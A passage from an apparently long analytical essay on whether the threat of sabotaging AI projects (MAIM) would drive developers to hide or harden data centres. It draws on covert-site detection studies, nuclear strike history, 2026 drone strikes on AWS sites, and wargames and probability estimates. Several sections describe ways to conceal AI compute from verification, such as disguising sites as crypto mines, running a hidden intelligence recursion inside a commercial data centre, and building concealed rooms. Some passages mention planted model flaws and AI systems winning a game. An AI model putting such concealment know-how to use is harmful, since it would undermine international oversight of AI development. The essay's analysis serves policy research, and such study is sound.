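Electricity records can also help reveal data centres, which use large amounts of power at a nearly constant rate, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, which suggests that a data centre could be disguised as one. A 0.1 MW data centre would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A hostile state could also refuse to give a foreign government access to the records.

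A developer could avoid the grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW of power. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to power a secret site of that size, though it would still have to remove the heat.

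*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers submerged sites with the power of 100,000 H100s and finds them technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Rivals would have the best chance of noticing a site during construction, because the pressure vessels come from only a few manufacturers and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once the site was running, its heat would be hard to detect except in very shallow or calm water, although underwater microphones or maintenance work might reveal the site.

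Construction may also expose a site on land. Satellites can spot excavation, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to tell a data centre from other underground projects this way. They rate detection through human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and careless employees, as highly feasible and think states could have it ready in under a year. A large secret project would need builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it.

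### What the public surveys find

404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* describes how Epoch AI looks for large sites using satellite images, construction permits and public statements. At one site, the power turbines looked connected, little construction remained, and Elon Musk had posted about the project, so Epoch AI's analysts concluded that 110,000 chips were operating there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* builds on Epoch AI's survey and recommends satellite images as one tool among several for monitoring agreements on AI.

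By November 2025, Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI had concentrated on large sites with good public evidence, so developers were not necessarily hiding the other 85 per cent. The survey shows that outsiders can know a great deal about the biggest projects while knowing little about where most chips are.

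Purchases are easier to trace than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming individual owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

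A million chips drawing one kilowatt each would need about 1,000 MW, slightly more than Colossus 2. Purchase records alone therefore can't rule out a hidden site as large as the biggest known one, though its heat and power supply would probably reveal it. Future chips should be easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block this supply chain for months or years. That would limit a secret project's growth, but a developer could still use chips it had already hidden.

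Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that rivals could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners made no effort to hide them. If the owners did try to hide them, nobody could rule out covert sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They give size limits but do not estimate the chance of finding a covert site or how long a search would take. They describe active concealment as under-investigated.

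Those missing numbers matter for MAIM. Suppose satellites, purchase records and spies each have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site in time. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent, well short of the 95 per cent in the earlier example.

Spreading a secret project over many sites increases the chance of discovery. If rivals had a 10 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The developer might lose only a tenth of its computing power, but rivals would then know to look for the rest.

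### Hiding what a known site is doing

A developer could hide an intelligence recursion in a publicly known data centre by running it while continuing to serve customers from the same site. Satellite images can show how much cooling equipment a building has, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing a new AI system.

A rival with detailed electricity data might notice a long training run. Epoch AI notes that power demand is fairly predictable during training, whereas research and everyday use of models cause larger fluctuations. The data would reveal less about recursive self-improvement carried out mainly by AI agents, because agents run finished models, just as commercial services do.

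A developer could also hide extra chips inside a known site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking a data centre's design for concealed rooms, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Such a room would share the building's power and cooling, so it would produce few signs of its own.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check how known sites use their chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that verifying rules on AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would require special equipment inside the data centres. Rivals can't install it without the owner's consent, so for now they depend on spies and hackers to learn what happens there.

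Even if a project conceals its activity, a rival that attacks on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, can strike the building and its cooling equipment. But a government would need considerable confidence before destroying a major commercial site that millions of people were using.

### How efficiency gains shrink the target

Hiding becomes easier as developers learn to do the same work with less power. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a training run that needs 1,000 MW today will need about 111 MW in two years, other things being equal.

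Better chips provide some of this gain. Scher and Thiergart cite an increase in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, with a central estimate of 2.8. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is between 2.9 and 8.4 times a year.

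| Gain in efficiency each year | Power needed after two years | Time until the run needs only 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (better chips alone) | 391 MW | About 10 years |
| 3 times | 111 MW | About 4 years |
| 4.5 times (chips and the central estimate for algorithms) | 49 MW | About 3 years |
| 8.4 times (chips and the fastest estimate for algorithms) | 14 MW | About 2 years |

At 10 MW, the run would be near the limit of what satellites have reliably found in public tests. A developer could reach that power level sooner by using half the power for twice as long, but rivals would then have more time to discover the project.

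These rates are uncertain. Ho and his colleagues used results from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well models predicted text, which may not reflect progress in automated research. A secret project would benefit only if it could obtain the newer chips and learn about the better algorithms. If every developer became more secretive, new methods would spread more slowly.

The most advanced projects are also getting larger. Epoch AI forecasts that the biggest training runs in 2030 will draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW, so a developer trying to match them would have more to hide, even as today's best capabilities become easier to reproduce. Whether efficiency helps a secret project therefore depends on what its owner needs to achieve. If a fixed level of ability is enough to begin a dangerous recursion, the required site will shrink until rivals can no longer find it. A developer that has to stay ahead of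 a fast-growing rival will need far more computing power, unless it has better algorithms.

The efficiency figures suggest that the loss of visibility Barnett and Scher warned about could come within a few years for projects at today's level of ability, but perhaps not for the most advanced work at that point.

### Which response is cheapest

For a developer that already owns large data centres, hiding what those centres do is the cheapest response. The developer could start at once, with no new building and only modest extra spending on secrecy. The advantage should last at least until states agree on a way to check how the chips are being used, which Harack and colleagues think is a few years away even with serious effort.

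Linking sites is more an engineering problem than a financial one. It could make projects harder to destroy over the next several years, especially if companies build the networks anyway to get enough electricity. Secret sites make little sense today for a run that needs 1,000 MW, but if efficiency triples each year, the same run could need only about 100 MW in two years and 10 MW in four. Burial would take at least three years even on Hall's estimate, and considerably longer if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right.

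## Cases of sabotage and strikes, from nuclear programmes to data centres

Governments have attacked one another's nuclear programmes several times, and the targets' responses are the closest available evidence on whether sabotage drives projects into hiding. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Critics can point to Iraq, which began a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed its reactor.

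Harvard University's Belfer Center counts arguably only three attacks that singled out nuclear infrastructure: raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. The count leaves out attacks during wider wars, covert sabotage and the strikes on Iran in June 2025.

### Pressure on Iraq before the strike

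France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build the weapon, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), which draws on the accounts of Iraqi nuclear scientists.

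Israel responded in steps that resemble MAIM's escalation ladder. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes them in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israel first tried to persuade France to cancel the sale, then leaked alarming stories to the press and warned that "other actions" might follow. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core while it sat in a French warehouse. Bombers also attacked the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins, whom Ramberg presumes Israel sent, killed three scientists working on the project. Iran bombed the reactor site in Iraq in September 1980 but hit only secondary buildings, according to a CIA report quoted in Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

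Iraq neither stopped work on the reactor nor hid it. This fits neither the hope of MAIM's proponents that mild sabotage will warn a developer off nor the fear of its critics that it will drive the developer to work in secret. Iraq may have had little choice, since it could not build such a reactor without France, and France insisted on inspections. A leading AI company with its own engineers would have more freedom to move or conceal its work.

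In a small sign of what was to come, Iraq kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the plant for a few months after the Iranian raid, claiming that the bombing had left it unsafe. Some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

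### How much time the strike bought

Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later suggested as many as 15 years. Reiter doubts that the strike caused any substantial delay. Much of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have produced if it had survived. The table gives four of the estimates Reiter collected, with the time each implies for producing 5 kg. A very sophisticated bomb needs that much, and Iraq might have needed more.

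| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, even though all four are for the same reactor, of a known French design. Governments assessing a rival's AI project would usually have less information, and the most frightened government might again produce the most alarming estimate.

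Iraq would also have needed to hide the plutonium from inspectors. French technicians were at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. Reiter calculates that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kg. It would also have used more fuel than ordinary research, and France would have noticed because it supplied the fuel. He concludes that inspectors would probably have caught Iraq and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

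Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the strike, argues that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991 because the strike had forced it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably have had no weapon by then even with the reactor intact, because it had not yet solved several other problems, such as how to set off a bomb and how to make it small enough to deliver.

Reiter's argument is stronger, since Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 doesn't show what would have happened without the strike. But his account relies on inspectors keeping their access for years in a country that had already shut some of them out. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) takes a middle position in *Revisiting Osirak*, finding that the strike pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme.

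### The covert programme that followed

Iraq set up that programme in September 1981, three months after the strike. Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), writes that the programme had its own organisation and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and brought him back to work on it. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would have to build it in secret.

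According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He credits the figures to Jafar and to Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences, although two former senior American officials defended him. The figures are best read as a sign that the programme became much larger.

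Iraq hid the new work carefully. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while Iraq built elsewhere. He reportedly said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities and to hide their heat from reconnaissance. They also learned to build walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving enough of the structure to rebuild quickly.

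More staff and money did not bring quick success. Fields describes progress from 1981 to 1987 as fitful. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) summarises Braut-Hegghammer as finding that secrecy slowed the work. Iraq began planning a secret plutonium reactor in 1985 but had largely abandoned the idea by 1988. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected these to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. Albright estimated that it would have had enough for two by 1995.

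Iraq did hurry once it faced a major war. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build a bomb from highly enriched fuel that France had delivered in 1980 and that Israel's bombing had not destroyed. Some United Nations inspectors thought this could have produced a nuclear device by mid-1991, but Reiter thinks Iraq was further away. This gives some support to the argument that a state expecting an attack will try to finish first. But haste may not be enough, since the war began before Iraq had built a bomb.

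American-led forces bombed Iraq in 1991 without knowing the full extent of its hidden nuclear programme. They missed significant parts of it, and inspectors had to destroy the rest. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, judges that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

On these estimates, Iraq would have built a bomb about 12 to 14 years after the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay dangerous projects for some years, so a delay of that length would count as success if the strike had caused it. But Israel and its allies lost sight of the programme during that time. Iraq's experience also casts some doubt on Hendrycks's view that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could not stay secret. The comparison is limited because satellites are much better now and Iraq's few centrifuges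 gave off far less heat than a large AI data centre.

### Whether the strike caused the programme

Braut-Hegghammer says that the June 1981 strike triggered a weapons programme that did not previously exist. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, also claims that the programme began only afterwards. Reiter thinks this is probably an overstatement, given Saddam's earlier orders. But Braut-Hegghammer accepts that Iraq was already pursuing a weapons capability, though in a "directionless and disorganized" way, and both Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter find that Saddam became much more committed after the strike.

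The timing and Saddam's reported words to Jafar are good evidence that the strike mattered. So is a forecast dated 17 August 1981, which appears in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). In it, the State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the raid had temporarily set Iraq back but might have heightened its interest in acquiring nuclear weapons. The analysts wrote this before Iraq set up the covert programme, so hindsight could not have influenced them. The CIA was less sure, and in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) it called the strike a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

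Other causes could have produced some of the same behaviour. The Independent says that the strike and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms, and that this drove the programme underground. Reiter acknowledges that Iraq might eventually have turned to secret work anyway if inspectors had kept it from using the reactor, but thinks the strike probably made it do so sooner.

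The strike therefore probably explains the timing and secrecy of the covert programme better than it explains Saddam's desire for a bomb. That fits the critics' argument about MAIM, but Iraq went underground only after an actual attack, and years of threats and smaller acts of sabotage had not had that effect. According to Carpenter and Grufman, Braut-Hegghammer also considered Iraq unusual and warned against using it to predict how other states would respond.

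### The Syrian reactor that nobody rebuilt

Syria built its reactor at Al Kibar, in the east of the country, with North Korean help and without telling inspectors. Israel found the site anyway and destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Syria had hidden the project from the beginning, so the concealment was not a response to the strike.

Ramberg concludes that military action can end a nuclear programme if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq partly lacked that capacity. France declined to replace Osirak even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay, and Iraq's own attempt to design a reactor never got beyond theoretical studies. But Iraq had enough scientists to try another route to a bomb.

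The leading AI developers are more like Iraq than Syria in that they have the engineers to start again. But a country that depended on foreign chips might struggle to replace a destroyed data centre if its suppliers refused to sell, however good its researchers were. The Syrian case suggests that an attack does the most lasting damage when the target cannot make or buy a replacement.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, takes a more favourable view of both strikes. It argues that later events delayed the two programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. In Iraq, those events included the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, which would have made it hard to rebuild a reactor. A government that sabotaged an AI project could not count on later events to prolong the delay in the same way.

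INSS and Reiter disagree about whether the Osirak strike succeeded, but agree that states learned from it to protect their facilities. Reiter names Iraq, North Korea and Iran as states that tried to disperse and conceal their facilities after 1981, and INSS says that Israel's enemies built more difficult targets. The North Korean and Iranian cases come closer to testing the effect of a threat, because Israel had not bombed either state when it took these precautions. But both states also feared the United States, so Osirak may not have been their main reason.

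### Stuxnet and the buried plant at Fordow

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It became public in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, writes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Ramberg thinks cyberattacks on the centrifuges delayed Iran by only months.

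Abecassis expects a similar attack on AI chips to fall well short of destroying them all. A large project may use different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and staff who noticed the attack could turn off the power. If saboteurs destroyed 11 per cent of a project's chips on the first day of a 100-day training run, and the rest could continue the run, it would take about 112 days. The comparison covers only attacks on hardware. Sabotage that corrupted the model itself could waste much more time, especially if nobody noticed until the end.

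Stuxnet did not stop Iran's nuclear programme. Some years later, Ramberg described the programme as far more advanced and better hardened than Iraq's had ever been, with significant quantities of uranium enriched to as much as 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade than most power reactors need. This doesn't show that Stuxnet made Iran work any faster.

Stuxnet also cannot explain Iran's best-known protective measure, building the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, because Western leaders revealed the plant in 2009, before the worm became public. Iran more likely buried the plant because it feared bombing, and the mountain did protect it from bombs, though it did not keep it secret.

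Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reported that Iran had told the IAEA Fordow was undamaged. It noted that Israel lacked the munitions to reach deeply buried sites and described the United States as unlikely to provide them. On 22 June, American bombers struck Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. American officials said the strikes had set the programme back around two years, but a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months.

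Fordow's depth thus protected it from Israel but not from the United States. It may also have drawn the United States into the conflict, since Israel needed an ally with heavier bombs to threaten the plant from the air. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared that good defences around AI projects would similarly leave rivals with only their most dangerous options. Burying a site might deter attacks better if every state able to penetrate it were reluctant to start a war with its owner.

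In June 2025, Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* predicted that many in Tehran would call for a redoubled effort to build a bomb. The prediction is hard to test because Iran had only eight months to respond before a larger war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

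Iran also illustrates the danger of stopping just short of a red line. A state that could build nuclear weapons quickly but has not done so has what analysts call a threshold capability. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) explains that such a state may deter its enemies, who fear that an attack would prompt it to build the bomb, but may also invite a preventive strike. Iran's capability did not prevent the strikes of June 2025. An AI developer that approached an intelligence recursion in small steps would run a similar risk, even if it did not intend to go further.

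Kunal Singh, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees the use of force against Iran more as punishment than denial. He thinks the attacks matter less for the delay they cause than for making the threat of further attacks credible. Ramberg thinks air strikes cannot stop a determined state unless the attacker repeats them or inspectors finish the job. If Iran is the right comparison for MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, rivals should expect to sabotage a determined developer more than once, and each attack would give the developer another reason to improve its defences.

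### Why the record may mislead

If a government abandons a weapons programme because it expects an attack, nobody has to bomb the programme, and historians may never learn why it ended. Studies of actual strikes therefore concentrate on states that earlier threats had failed to deter. Debs and Monteiro argue, according to Singh, that an implicit threat should be enough to stop a weak state without a protective ally. If they are right, Iraq and Iran were exceptions, and the record of strikes makes threats look less effective than they are.

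Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* avoids part of this problem by including cases where governments considered bombing nuclear facilities but decided against it. He finds that attacks are relatively rare. Rivals may have spared a state because it looked less dangerous or better able to retaliate, so comparing it with Iraq wouldn't isolate the effect of a strike either.

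The attackers also chose relatively weak targets. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, and each would have to consider the risk of nuclear war before bombing the other's data centres. So they might rely more on covert sabotage, for which Stuxnet is a better precedent than Osirak.

AI projects also differ from nuclear ones in ways that affect recovery. A developer can keep spare copies of a trained model and its code, whereas a state cannot copy plutonium. Computing equipment has many commercial uses, so a developer can rebuild a data centre without revealing its plans for it. Nuclear programmes, however, often had years to recover. Stuxnet's delay of several months mattered little to a programme that lasted decades, but an AI developer delayed that long could lose its lead over a rival only months behind.

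### Drones and data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have also been attacked. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the company confirmed drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, described this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

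The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Services including banking and payments suffered outages, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

The attack also exposed a weakness in the usual way of dispersing computing. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. If each zone had a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident in any given month, and those accidents were independent, two or more zones would fail together in only about 3 months out of 10,000. But an attacker can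 disable several zones on the same day, so a developer that spread its work out to survive sabotage would need sites far enough apart, or numerous enough, that one barrage could not disable most of them.

Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states in retaliation for the strikes that killed Khamenei, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). It was not trying to prevent superintelligence. Iranian state media later said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). State media had reason to present the damage as deliberate, and Amazon reported a near miss only at Bahrain. But the claim isn't far-fetched. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and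 the UAE* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, although the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether states would use force to stop an AI project. It does show that a government at war may regard data centres as legitimate targets and that drones can disable them for some time. Hendrycks expects capable states to use cyberattacks instead, but Iran may have wanted the damage to be visible.

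### Telling one motive from another

The danger of war gives operators a reason unrelated to MAIM to protect their data centres. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. A company that added air defences in the Gulf, or moved its customers' data elsewhere, would be responding to an enemy that had already attacked.

Companies can take similar measures for other reasons. They link data centres mainly to get enough electricity, for example, and a company might put servers in an old mine because it already owns the site. Even if these decisions made sabotage harder, they would not show that a threat of preventive sabotage had changed a developer's behaviour.

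Better evidence would be a change in developers' behaviour that only fear of preventive sabotage explained well. For example, a developer far from any war might pay for a buried site despite having enough power and space above ground, or conceal progress it would normally advertise. If several developers did this soon after a rival government announced its red lines, MAIM's critics would have a much stronger case than Osirak gives them.

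Developers have had little occasion to respond in this way so far. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why governments were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. He suggested that researchers try to identify what would lead the United States or China to start.

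## Tabletop games and expert probability estimates

Tabletop games are one way to look for those conditions. Players act as governments and companies, and an organiser tells them the result of each decision. Players can face choices that no real government has faced yet, but the organiser's assumptions determine much of the outcome.

### Sabotage that slowed both sides

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis draws on two exercises about US-China rivalry, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In these exercises, the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly, and he describes the result as stable. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halt development, though he cautions that the sample is limited.

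If real governments behaved this way, sabotage would not deter them, but it could still cause some of the delay that Hendrycks and Khoja want. For example, sabotage that cut a project's speed by a third would stretch a year's work to 18 months. The stability Abecassis saw is also weak evidence against Arnold's fear of a preemptive spiral. But Abecassis doesn't report whether the attacks led players to hide or fortify their projects, so his account supports only part of the critics' prediction.

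Intelligence Rising is an older game with a similar name. A group of academics has been developing it since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). It uses cards and dice, and players act as government leaders and company executives. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) identifies twelve recurring patterns in play. Cyberwarfare is widespread in the games, especially for espionage. Technology companies generally end up racing one another. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI at the same time, so no single winner emerges.

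The last of these patterns matters most for MAIM because a shared finish gives players less reason to rush or attack, much as in Mazarr's account of gradual progress. But a game's designers choose how fast a small lead can grow, and if automated research multiplied the leader's advantage, the game might produce a single winner more often.

In one game with similar roles, Alphabet, Google's parent company, surprised the other players by breaking an international agreement and pursuing AGI. China responded with cyberattacks and overt conventional strikes on the company's headquarters in California. That is close to what MAIM's proponents say a frightened government would do. The game also fits the critics' worry about poor visibility, since the other players discovered the project only when AGI already seemed imminent. A single game can't show how often such attacks or late discoveries would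 happen.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress towards AGI. The researchers also want to know how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect players' strategies and tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

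RAND presents its first results as observations and hypotheses from early plays. Such results can reveal a motive or misunderstanding nobody had thought of, but they aren't estimates of how often governments would attack, hide or race. To test the objection to MAIM, organisers would need to run the same game with and without an open threat of sabotage. If 12 of 20 teams hid their projects under threat and 9 of 20 did so without one, the threat would explain at most a small part of the hiding, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

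Another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, suggests how American officials might react to a rival's project when nobody has threatened their own. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Participants advised a fictional president after intelligence agencies reported that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The participants then learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

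Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies. They also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A rival's ambitious programme was enough to prompt these proposals, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that much of the pressure to race would exist without MAIM.

Participants disagreed about how to treat China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their beliefs about the technology therefore strongly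 influenced their advice, as Mueller and Mazarr would expect.

Participants also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically believable. They had doubts about what the company had built even though it was asking for their help. A foreign government deciding whether to sabotage the company would probably have less information.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare scenario covers a different set of games, seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND wrote those attacks into the scenario, so they are not evidence that China would carry them out.

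The games are more useful for judging how a victim might respond. Players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart, and struggled to decide in time who was responsible and what to do. A saboteur might therefore escape retaliation. But a government can post guards, secure its networks or move equipment without knowing who attacked it, so this confusion could make protection more appealing than retaliation or negotiation.

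### How rules and players shape the result

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulated AGI race in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That judgement may be sensible, but a moderator with a different view of Chinese policy could have run a much calmer game.

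The instructions given to players can matter just as much. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, and again after the organisers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the organisers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. In earlier simulations by the researcher Kenneth Payne, which gave the players goals and a menu of moves, tactical nuclear weapons were used 95 per cent of the time.

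The organisers ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They add that limited resources make small samples and uncontrolled variables normal in wargaming. Their players were also AI models, which may not behave as people would. Still, the problem applies directly to games about MAIM. If an organiser tells each team to reach AGI first, the teams already have a reason to defy threats of sabotage. Teams told to keep their countries secure would have to decide for themselves whether racing helped.

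Changing one government's outlook can also reverse a game's outcome. In one play of another AGI game, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and humans kept control of AI. In a later play, China was the cautious power, but it had less leverage to obtain a treaty because the United States had more computing power and international influence. The AI systems won easily.

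Hiding is especially hard to represent in a tabletop game. The organiser has to keep a team's project secret from the other players and choose the odds that they discover it. Koopmanschap and Barten's study of covert data centres gives no such odds, so the organiser has to guess. The organiser must also decide how long it takes to bury a data centre. If burial takes five years and the game covers only two, no team will choose it, however much it fears an attack.

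AI 2027 is also the name of a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published in 2025. It is a detailed fictional story of a race to superintelligence, and China's actions in it reflect what the writers expected, not observations of Chinese policy. An exercise that starts from the same assumptions can show how people respond to them, but it can't provide independent evidence that they are correct.

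### Delaney's three-step estimate

In an analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney breaks the forecast that sabotage will restrain AI development into three steps and gives his own probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

Delaney puts the chance of the first step, that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, at about 70 per cent. By near-total disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power. China has strong reasons to follow American AI closely, but he notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore still misjudge what American companies' work would lead to.

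Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expects to be disempowered, attacks effectively enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. The possible attacks include hacking, hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, and assassinating leading researchers. He considers the milder attacks much more likely than missile strikes. China might hold back because it fears retaliation or hopes to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models.

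He also gives a 60 per cent chance to the last step, in which the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He thinks Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

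Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps happen.

Delaney considers hiding and hardening at the last step. The United States might keep racing despite the attacks, he writes, if work could continue in hardened underground data centres or through distributed training. But he argues that computing power is currently concentrated, and that China could catch up while the United States built its defences. China might also plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use those models in its armed forces, and burying the data centres would not remove that doubt.

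Someone more confident than Delaney that protection will work might give the last step only 30 per cent. The chance that all three steps happen would then fall to about 13 per cent. The table breaks down the remaining probability.

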